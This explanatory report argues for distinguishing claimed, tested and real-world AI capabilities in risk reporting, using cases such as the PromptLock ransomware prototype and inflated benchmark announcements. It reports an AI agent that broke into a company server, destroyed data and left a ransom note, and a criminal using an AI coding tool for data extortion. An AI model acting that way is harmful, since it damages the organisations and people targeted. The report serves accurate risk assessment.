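# Keeping claimed, demonstrated and deployed AI capabilities distinct in risk reporting

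## What claimed, demonstrated and deployed mean, and why the difference matters

Public statements about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do differ widely in the evidence behind them. A company may announce that its new system can break into a corporate network without publishing anything an outsider could check. Researchers may test the system on a simulated network and record that it got in. Or investigators may find that an intruder used the system to carry out a real break-in. The headline "AI can hack a company" could describe any of these cases, so someone who reads only the headline can't tell which one happened.

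A behaviour counts as *claimed* when someone asserts it and outsiders have no record of it that they can inspect. It counts as *demonstrated* when it occurred in a documented test or a planned study, and as *deployed* when it occurred in ordinary use. (A finer division has five stages: claimed, demonstrated in a test, demonstrated in a field trial, observed in use, and measured in use.)

"Deployed" is the easiest of the three terms to misread, because the industry also uses it for products. In the three-way division it applies to a behaviour, and whether the public can use the system is a separate fact. A chatbot with millions of users is a deployed system, but some of what it did in a laboratory may not have happened among those users.

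The categories matter because each calls for a different response. An unsupported claim is a reason to ask for evidence. A demonstration gives defenders something to prepare for. Deployment means there may already be victims, and somebody should be looking for them. Confusing a test with an attack can lead people to search for victims who don't exist or overlook real ones.

### Capability, tendency and risk

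The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A capability is therefore always relative to a set-up, which includes the version of the model, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets.

A tendency (usually called a "propensity" in the technical literature) is what a system does without being asked. A model may be able to break into a server but never try unless a user tells it to, while another may often mislead its users but do it badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which credits the distinction between capability and tendency to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, adds that completing a task once reveals little about when a system will attempt it or how reliably it will succeed.

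Risk is a different sort of quantity. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take nearly the same definition from an international safety standard that predates today's AI. For deliberate misuse, a crude version looks like this:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

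A test result bears mainly on the middle term, and only under the conditions of the test. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 30% of trials. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and nothing stands in their way, that suggests about 300 successes. If they make 10 attempts and a filter stops nine in ten, it suggests 0.3, or one success every three years or so. The score is the same in both worlds and the risk differs a thousandfold, before anyone has asked how bad a success would be. (The numbers are invented. For most real risks nobody knows the first term even roughly.)

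Some evaluators build this limit into their definitions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a potential to help an attacker, and treats actual harm as also depending on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters stand between the model's output and the user. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a literature review, found benchmark designers treating frequencies in their tests as probabilities of harm in the world. If a model fails 30 of 100 test questions, its 30% failure rate describes only those questions, which were often chosen because they were hard.

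Even as a measure of capability, a test score can be too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved nothing in a professional one. Scores also come out too high when the test questions were in the model's training data. They come out too low when testers fail to get the best out of the model, and outside groups have reportedly drawn stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had found. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Neither a reassuring score nor an alarming one is therefore a statement of risk.

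### The documents in which the categories meet

Much confusion is about what exactly somebody tested. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear in many of them. They propose that a *model* consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers set during training), while a *system* is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. In a case they describe, a Chinese court blamed the developers of the AlienChat application, not the underlying model, for obscene output because components the developers had added caused it. The distinction matters in risk reporting because a result for a bare model may not hold for the product that people use.

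A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks used to compare systems. *Red-teaming* is a search for weaknesses in which people or other AI systems try to make a system misbehave. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. Testers often switch safeguards off to see the worst a model can do. This is sensible, but the results don't show what an ordinary user would get.

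These results appear in documents such as model cards and system cards. A *model card* is a developer's summary of a model's purpose, training data, benchmark scores and safety features. A *system card* developed from the model card and is longer, with sections on tests, risks and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have adopted both unevenly. The cards contain mostly demonstrated results, along with assertions that the reader has to take on trust.

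*Incident databases* collect events. The one discussed below, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. News reports draw on cards, company announcements and databases, and condense them into a headline that many people read without the article. Policy documents come last and draw on all the earlier sources, sometimes months late.

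### PromptLock, August and September 2025

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET found the files on VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a suspicious program for scanning, and named them PromptLock. In the same announcement, ESET (2025) wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or a work in progress.

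The evidence was a program that experts could examine, with no sign that anyone had used it on a victim. ESET reported this accurately, but in dramatic language. In its press release of 27 August 2025, ESET repeated that PromptLock was a proof of concept, called the threat "very real" in the same sentence, and described "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate", although none of the evidence involved cybercriminals.

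News outlets differed in how cautiously they reported the discovery. Infosecurity Magazine put ESET's caveat around its second paragraph, and ITPro hedged in its headline, *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*. Tom's Hardware left out the caveat in *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, which carried the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". The article joked that AI had won over "at least some ransomware operators", although no such operators had turned up.

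Two other articles used the phrase "in the wild", which security people apply to malware that is loose among real targets. Witts (2025) used it to describe the discovery in the opening sentences of *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* put the subheading "Use in the wild" above a passage explaining that nobody had yet seen PromptLock target a victim. The phrase is easy to misuse because a file on a public scanning site is, in a loose sense, out in the world, but readers will take it to mean that the file has attacked someone.

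Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, and his colleagues then came forward as the creators of PromptLock, which they describe in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). They present it as a demonstration of feasibility "under controlled conditions" and acknowledge that the prototype lacks several functions a real attacker would want. Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). They had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

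On 3 September, ESET added a note to its page saying that the disclosure supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It wrote that "our findings remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but misleading to a reader who takes it to mean a crime.

Coverage of the correction introduced new errors. iTnews, which had heard from the university team, reported that ESET had judged the files to be working ransomware from malicious actors. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* likewise says that security analysts mistook the prototype for real malware. CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed a find "in the wild", but a few lines later recalled that ESET had told it at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept.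 ESET seems to have judged the code's stage of development correctly without knowing who wrote it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, well before 3 September. Both dates can be right if ESET took several days to update the page.

The OECD monitor uses AI to write its summaries and explanations. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* correctly classes the event as a hazard because no harm had occurred. But the entry also lists five news articles, each with its own AI-written assessment, and two of these assessments label the event an incident. One bases that label on the claim that the software "directly leads to harm" by encrypting users' data, which treats what the software is designed to do as something it has done. Counting the labels article by article would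 therefore add two AI ransomware incidents that never happened.

The correction did not settle the matter. When ESET announced its half-yearly threat report on 16 December 2025, it declared that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality", citing its discovery of PromptLock. ESET's summary of the report doesn't mention the university. Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, a policy news item based on the report, then called AI-driven malware "now an active threat", gave PromptLock as the example, and described it as "targeting systems globally". PromptLock was a laboratory prototype, and its authors had identified themselves three months earlier. A November 2025 overview from Google Cloud was more accurate, listing PromptLock as a proof of concept in a table that marks other malware families as "Observed in operations" or "Experimental".

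In the same week as ESET's announcement, the AI developer Anthropic reported a real case of AI-assisted extortion, in which a criminal used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The targets included health care providers, government bodies and emergency services, and The Japan Times (2025) gave the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* ("PoC" is short for proof of concept) contrasted the two cases, but used "ransomware" loosely, since Anthropic described the campaign as data theft and extortion. Infosecurity Magazine noted a separate case in the same report, in which a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute ransomware. The figures are Anthropic's own, about activity on its own service, and the news stories repeat them without checking them. Still, they concern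 real victims, and PromptLock had none. That criminals use AI in extortion and that PromptLock has attacked someone are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Criminal use soon followed the prototype. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a cyberattack from end to end in the real world. In late June an AI agent broke into a company's production server, encrypted or destroyed data and left a ransom note. The security firm Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the attack the first documented case of agentic ransomware. OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) correctly records it as an incident and describes the agent as acting "without human intervention". In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, however, Michael Clark of Sysdig said that the model's own decisions drove the attack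 but that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. On that evidence, the ability of an AI agent to carry out most of a ransomware attack should be classed as deployed, but not the ability to mount one with no human involved.

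## How to assign a stage to a statement

Classifying the JadePuffer attack required separating what the AI agent did from what the person behind it did. For PromptLock, the check was whether anyone had run the program against a victim. The procedure below puts checks like these in a fixed order, so that two people assessing the same statement have a fair chance of assigning the same label. The procedure is an untested proposal, although most of its parts have precedents in engineering, computer security and AI evaluation.

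1. Rewrite the statement so that it names the system version, the behaviour, the setting and the outcome.
2. Find the record behind the statement and note who made it.
3. Assign one of five stages.
4. Record the test conditions and the release status separately.
5. Compare the stage that the document implies with the stage that its evidence supports.
6. Write down what evidence would move the statement up or down.

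### Rewriting the statement and finding its record

A statement can be assigned a stage only if it specifies which system acted, what it did and where. "AI can hack a company" leaves all three open. A more specific version would be "Model X, version 2, working from a command line without human help, gained administrator access to a simulated network of 20 machines". Some statements contain two behaviours and need to be split, as in the JadePuffer case.

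A statement about a capability needs to identify more than the model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) attribute every reported result to a configured system with four parts: the model, the software around it (the "harness", which includes prompts, memory, tools and rules for retrying), the environment it acts in, and the user or institution that gives it authority. They do this because changing the commands a model can use, or how it receives their results, can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

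Rewriting a statement also requires deciding how broad it is. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) check a claim by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. They use the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from open-ended questions. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. Because all three claims rest on the same test, someone who skipped the rewriting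 could mark them all as demonstrated.

The record is the earliest document that describes what happened in enough detail to check, such as a test report, a set of logs or an investigator's account. A news story that repeats a press release is a record only of the press release. Who made the record matters because each kind of source has its own gaps. In Zhu and Cai's classification, a developer's system card or product announcement can establish that a system exists and what the developer's own tests found, but it typically lacks independent replication and complete denominators. A peer-reviewed benchmark paper is good evidence of performance on the published task, but not of how a system performs with live permissions or changing interfaces. Zhu and Cai attach the quality of evidence to a particular claim, never permanently to a system. Stages should likewise be assigned to individual statements,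 because one model can be the subject of a dozen statements at different stages.

### The five stages and their entry tests

A statement gets the latest stage whose entry test its record passes.

| Stage | Entry test | Typical record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed | An identifiable person or organisation asserts the behaviour, and outsiders have no record of it that they can inspect. | Launch announcement |
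| Demonstrated in a test | A record describes the task, the conditions that the testers set and what the system did, and the behaviour occurred. | Red-team report |
| Demonstrated in a field trial | The behaviour occurred in a planned study with real users, real tasks or a real workplace. | Results of a hospital trial |
| Observed in use | At least one documented case occurred in ordinary use, outside any test, and evidence ties it to the system. | Incident investigation |
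| Measured in use | Someone has counted the cases in ordinary use and states the numerator, the denominator, the period and the method of finding them. | Analysis of sampled conversations |

A developer's own test report is enough to classify a statement as *demonstrated* if readers can learn from it what the testers asked for and what the system did. "Our internal tests confirm this" is not enough, however honest it is. A statement therefore stays *claimed* even when the developer has good evidence that it can't safely publish, for example about biological weapons. *Claimed* means only that outsiders have to take the speaker's word, not that the statement is false.

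A field trial differs from a test in that it involves real people, tasks or workplaces. A simulated clinic with actors as patients is a test, while nurses who use the system on their own wards as part of a planned study are taking part in a field trial. Use is ordinary when nobody set up the activity to study the system. Tests that accidentally reach live systems are harder to classify, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, codes incidents with separate fields for test and deployment.

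Even a large count needs a denominator to qualify as a measurement. If a company reports that it closed 400 accounts for fraud, the behaviour counts as observed in use, but outsiders can't tell whether the 400 came from ten thousand accounts or ten million. A count of zero can also be a measurement, as long as the method would have caught a case. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 conversations and find no cases, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at about 3 divided by the sample size.

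Behaviours don't have to pass through the stages in order. Criminals may do something with a model before any laboratory has thought of testing for it. Nor is a later stage always stronger evidence. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, a format for reporting behavioural problems in AI models much as doctors report cases, ranks evidence on four levels, from self-reports and anecdotes up to controlled experiments that an independent group has repeated. All eight of its cases from field observation sit at the lowest level, and the one at the third level comes from a laboratory. That ranking suits someone who wants to know how sure to be about a cause. The stages answer a different question, which is how far outside the laboratory the behaviour has turned up. (Field observations in *M-CARE* include an AI agent's reports about itself. Without logs or another record of the behaviour, those would stay at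 claimed.)

When the record is too thin or too disputed to settle the stage, the best label is a range, such as "claimed or demonstrated in a test", with the earlier stage as the headline. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a grading scheme for AI agents, handles missing evidence this way. It reports a level as undetermined between two bounds when its judges couldn't see the files they needed.

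### Test conditions and release status

A stage leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret a result. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists two groups of facts to record about the system under evaluation. The first identifies the system: its name, its version, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a purpose). The second describes how it ran, including the mode of access, settings, tools and budget. The record of test conditions proposed here covers both groups and adds the safeguards, prompts, any human help, the number of attempts, and whether the setting was simulated or live.

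The number of attempts shows why these details matter. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). "The model broke in" could describe a test with one attempt or a test with ten.

Release status has four values: researchers only, the developer's staff, selected customers, or the public. It should be recorded separately because it can vary independently of the stage. For example, a program used only by its developer's staff may have deleted a supplier's files, while a popular public chatbot may have misbehaved only in a laboratory. A single scale from laboratory to market would rank the chatbot far above the program, so anyone using it to find out who had been harmed would look at the chatbot first.

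Zhu and Cai object to single ladders for a similar reason. Writers call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, richer software, longer tasks or access to more consequential surroundings, but none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model can have broad credentials. Zhu and Cai also treat a product's availability as evidence that somebody deployed an interface, but not that it works reliably.

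### Comparing the document with its evidence

Few documents name a stage, so the reader must infer one from the wording. "Can", with no source, suggests that someone has seen the system do it, at least in a test. "Criminals are using" suggests that the use has been observed, and "one user in fifty" suggests that it has been measured. Attribution lowers the implied stage, so "the company says its model can" implies only a claim. The labeller should copy out the words behind the inference, because careful readers will sometimes interpret the same sentence differently.

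A statement contains a stage error when it implies a different stage from the one the evidence supports. TechRadar's subheading "Use in the wild" overstated PromptLock's stage by implying ordinary use when the evidence showed only a test. A writer understates the stage by calling real cases "only a proof of concept" or by classifying what employees did in their daily work as "testing". Headlines and articles often imply different stages, and each then needs its own label.

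The last step is to state what evidence would change the stage. A statement at "demonstrated in a test" would move up if an investigator documented a real case, and down if the testers withdrew their result or it emerged that a person had done the decisive part. Time alone doesn't lower a stage. A new version of the system needs its own assessment, because evidence about version 2 is a reason to test version 3 but doesn't show what version 3 can do. It is best to write these conditions down before new evidence arrives, when nobody yet has an interest in shifting them. Forecasters can also reuse them when they word a question.

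### Three invented statements

The sentence "Corvid 3 can break into corporate networks on its own" comes from a launch announcement for a system the developer has given to selected customers. The rewritten version leaves unknown which tools Corvid 3 used, what access it gained and what kind of network it entered. There is no test report, so the stage is claimed. The announcement overstates the evidence because "can" implies a demonstration. On the same evidence, a newspaper could print "the company says Corvid 3 can break into corporate networks" without making a stage error. One documented test run would move the statement to demonstrated.

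The headline "Hospital chatbots are leaking patient records" is based on a paper about one product, Wardline 1.4, which thirty hospitals use. The researchers loaded a copy with fictitious records, left its filters on, and persuaded it to reveal another patient's details in 14 of 50 attempts. Experts wrote the prompts and could send up to 20 messages per attempt. The stage is therefore "demonstrated in a test", and the release status is "selected customers". The headline overstates both the stage and the breadth, because it implies real leaks from several products. The 28% success rate, like any test score, is not the chance of a leak in real use. The hospitals still have good reason to search their logs, and one confirmed leak would move the statement to "observed in use".

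*"During testing, an experimental purchasing agent placed a few unintended orders."* This sentence comes from a company's safety report on an agent it has not released. According to the appendix, office staff bought real supplies through the agent for six weeks because their old software had broken down. The agent placed 2,100 orders. The accounts department checked every one and found 3 for goods that nobody had requested, which the suppliers delivered and billed for. Nobody had planned a study, so the behaviour's stage is "measured in use", at a rate of 1 in 700, and the agent's release status is "developer's staff". The phrase "during testing" understates how the agent was used. If the appendix had described a planned pilot, the right stage would be "field trial". The rate is rough in either case because it rests on only three events, and its 95% range runs from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in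 240.

### What earlier schemes contribute

The oldest relevant precedent is NASA's technology readiness levels, which it introduced for space projects. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the European Commission, applies the nine levels to AI. They run from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked successfully in operation. The report groups levels 1 to 4 as laboratory work, 5 and 6 as work in a simulated environment, and 7 to 9 as work in the real environment. These groups roughly follow the progression from test to use.

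Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found readiness alone too coarse a measure for AI, so they plotted it against generality, the range of tasks and conditions a technology can handle. Only narrow technologies reached high readiness levels. A self-driving train, for example, may be ready for a subway but not for the general railways, so a statement that assigns a stage has to name the setting it applies to.

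Readiness levels fit risk badly in one respect. They track progress on something engineers are trying to make work, but engineers don't try to make a chatbot leak patient records. A chatbot at level 9 may have dangerous behaviours for which the only evidence is somebody's word.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) turns the scale into a working process for development teams. A project passes a review before each new level, and a card that stays with it records its data sources, assumptions and known limits. The sample card, for software that analyses brain tissue, includes a warning that nobody has validated the model for other diseases. A system has the same level as its least mature part, and any change to a deployed version sends it back to level 7, the integration stage, or earlier. The rule that a new version starts again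 adapts this idea. But the process requires access to code, data and reviewers, so it is of little use to an outsider who has only a press release.

Computer security has the closest precedent. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" field with three values. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The scoring standard for ordinary software flaws has a similar field. It distinguishes flaws with no known exploit, flaws with a proof of concept, and flaws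 that attackers have used, as Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* explains.

The ATLAS labels show that a short scale like this is practical enough for working defenders, but they apply to techniques, not to statements about one system. A technique counts as "realized" after a single incident anywhere, so the owner of a particular product learns little about that product from the label. ATLAS also has no label for an assertion without a record or for a known frequency.

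The idea of keeping a finding separate from the evidence for it comes from *AgentStripes* (October 2026), which grades how well developers engineered one released version of an AI agent, from 0 to 7 stripes. Judges rate 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a time limit, from 0 to 3. A separate scale records the evidence for each rating. It starts at E0, where the judges could not assess the capability, and rises through documentation, code, the developer's own runs, a test suite that anyone can repeat and the assessor's own tests to tests by an independent party. An agent can't earn more than two stripes until actual runs have shown its safety behaviours. Naik and colleagues, who describe the levels as not yet validated, tried the scheme on 30 public agents using only code and documentation. Seventeen received one stripe, one received two and the other 12 stayed undetermined. The evidence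 scale has no level for behaviour seen in ordinary use.

The Stanford guide has the same gap because it starts from benchmarks rather than incidents, though its three questions cover the first, second and fifth steps of the procedure well. Zhu and Cai add a useful rule that demonstrating a capability does not establish how often it succeeds, which is why observed and measured are separate stages. Their source categories include research papers, technical specifications and company documents, but not incident investigations.

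### How to test the proposal

Whether the stages work is an empirical question, and the simplest experiment is to have two people label the same statements without consulting each other. The raw percentage of matching labels flatters any scheme, since two people who guessed would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

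The chance figure depends on how often each person uses each label. Suppose both people label 40% of the statements "demonstrated in a test", 30% "claimed" and 20% "observed in use", and give each of the remaining two labels to 5%. They would match by chance on 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025, or about 30% of statements. If they match on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.71. Naik and colleagues use 0.667 on a related coefficient as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, so 0.71 would narrowly pass.

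Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. If each person labels 90% of the statements "demonstrated in a test" and the rest "claimed", chance agreement is 82%, and the same 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. The sample should therefore mix system cards, incident databases, news reports and policy documents, with enough cases of the rarer stages.

In the *AgentStripes* trial, two panels of language-model judges saw the same evidence on all 30 agents and gave 27 of them the same level. One panel's headline levels were nine zeros, twenty ones and one two, and the other's were ten zeros, nineteen ones and one two. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is 0.79. In a separate comparison of 22 agents, where the evidence shown to the panels had mostly changed, only 11 levels matched and kappa was 0.09. The judges were all from one family of models,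 so these results may not apply to people. They are still a reason to expect that people will disagree more when they find different records than when they read the same record. An experiment on the stages should measure both kinds of disagreement, first with a fixed folder of evidence for each statement and then with each person searching alone.

Stage errors need a separate kappa because they depend on two judgements, the implied stage and the supported stage. If a labeller gets each right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the labeller will get both right only 81% of the time.

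Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to test them on old cases whose facts are now known. Labellers could receive only what was public about PromptLock on 28 August 2025, before the university team's role became widely known, and the experimenters could compare their labels with what came out later. A further experiment could show the same news story to two groups of readers, with a stage label for only one group, and ask both whether the event had happened to a real victim. If the label makes no difference to the answers, it isn't worth adding.

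### The objection that labels add false precision

The five labels can make evidence look more settled than it is. One lucky run and 500 runs by an independent laboratory both count as "demonstrated in a test", and a reader who sees only the label can't tell them apart.

*AgentStripes* shows a problem with combining a rating and its evidence in one score. It multiplies each rating by a credit for its evidence, 0.50 for documentation and usually 0.70 for code. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard that a judge can see in the code, which earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues call the credits uncalibrated and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score.

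The stages avoid this problem only if nobody does arithmetic with them. They are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined, so an "average stage of 2.6" would be meaningless. Naik and colleagues also hold that a stripe count is not a result on its own, and require the range, the date and the versions with it. A stage should likewise appear with its rewritten statement, test conditions and release status. If experiments show that people can't reliably tell a field trial from ordinary use, the scheme should use fewer labels, and it can fall back on the three-way division into claimed, demonstrated and deployed.

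Without a label, writers usually use a sentence such as "AI can hack a company" rather than a careful paragraph. Readers infer a stage from that sentence anyway, without seeing the evidence. The label "Demonstrated in a test, on a simulated network, with safeguards off" commits the writer to less than the unlabeled sentence does.

The objection is stronger when it is about how people will read the labels. They can mistake a stage for a certificate, or a late stage for a high risk. In the purchasing example, unwanted office supplies reach the last of the five stages. A single laboratory run in which a model gave real help with a dangerous pathogen would be far more worrying, but it would reach only the second.

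## How to read a model card or system card

A system card can run to more than a hundred pages and contain dozens of statements at different stages, so few readers will take every statement through all six steps of the procedure. A quicker approach is to check the version of the model, the meaning of its risk level, the conditions of the test, and the step from the result to the conclusion. These four checks work just as well on the launch posts where developers publish the same scores.

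### Was the tested model the released one?

OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 in December 2024 and released a different model under the same name in April 2025. The most impressive scores came from the December model.

The best-documented comparison uses ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were long hard for AI systems. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the benchmark and tested both models itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

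ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the December model and the released o3. The released o3 was a different model, had less computing power for each question, could handle images, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI also hadn't trained it directly on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, whereas it had trained the December model on 75% of that dataset, though the scores came from puzzles in a separate, semi-private set. Since all of this changed at once, an outsider can't tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

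The released model, at its high reasoning setting, returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 of them right. Its score is 82% if the missing answers are excluded and about 30% if they count as failures. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard, partly because the answers that came back first tended to be correct.

In December OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Most rival models solved about 2% at the time. In April Epoch tested the released model and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed in between.

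There is another possible reason for the gap. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch didn't know what lay behind the higher score, which might have involved extreme computing power, extra tools or a vote among many answers. So the released model roughly matched the lower December score, and some of the apparent decline may come from people remembering only the higher one. The 25% figure was *claimed*, because outsiders had no record of how OpenAI got it. The December ARC-AGI scores were *demonstrated in a test*, but for a model that the public never received. (OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath's development and, according to Epoch AI, has exclusive access to part of it. That doesn't show that o3 had seen the problems, but readers of the score needed to know it.)

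In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that developers could not download. Meta, unlike OpenAI, gave its variant a different name from the start, but LMArena's operators complained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. They also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder noted that the variant consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them, with frequent emoticons.

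The experimental version of Maverick had ranked second on LMArena. A social-media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the downloadable version 32nd. Rank is a crude measure, because models thirty places apart can have similar ratings. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. Its better objection is that Meta never stated that the result didn't apply to the downloadable version.

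| Benchmark and model | Version behind the announcement | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 | 75.7% with limited computing, 87.5% with 172 times as much | 41% on low, 53% on medium |
| FrontierMath, o3 | More than 25% | About 10% |
| LMArena, Llama 4 Maverick | 2nd place | 32nd place |

These scores are now out of date, as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But readers of current announcements face the same problem, as Forlini (2026) showed in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* by comparing archived copies of the launch post. ARC Prize had measured Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness and at 63% with the standard one. The post gave 99.99%. OpenAI also raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, then looked into changing it back because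 the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, harness and run. That is true of many scores, but it doesn't explain the 37-point gap between Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results with the two harnesses.

Readers can make this check by comparing the full version name, the reasoning setting and the harness, which are often in a footnote, with what the developer offers its customers. If they differ, the score may be accurate for a system that the reader can't use.

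### Does the risk level report a finding or a precaution?

Several developers assign each new model a risk level, which determines how strict its safeguards must be. Sometimes a developer assigns a level because tests found a dangerous capability. In other cases the level is a *precautionary rating*, which means the developer could not rule the capability out. The safeguards may be identical in both cases, so a reader has to look for the reason behind the level.

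In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of security measures and safeguards. ASL-3 is for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed that threshold. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule out the risk.

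Anthropic did have worrying evidence from a trial described in the system card. People had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

TIME magazine covered the decision on the day of the release. In an interview for the article, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in internal tests at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. He added that the company was not claiming the model was dangerous, only that it couldn't rule this out. The trial demonstrated that Opus 4 helps people write a better-scoring plan. Nobody in the trial made anything, so whether such a plan would lead to a weapon remained a matter of judgement. Readers who forget Kaplan's caveat may wrongly conclude that tests showed the model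 can teach people to make biological weapons. Dismissing the decision as "only a precaution" would be the opposite mistake, because it ignores the difference between 25% and 63%.

No developer can ethically let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether they succeed, so a biological rating in a 2026 card has to rest on substitute tests, as the 2025 one did. These include question sets, written planning exercises, expert probing, and laboratory work with harmless materials. A reader should check which of these the developer used and whether it compared people with and without access to the model. A high score on a question set alone is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the work.

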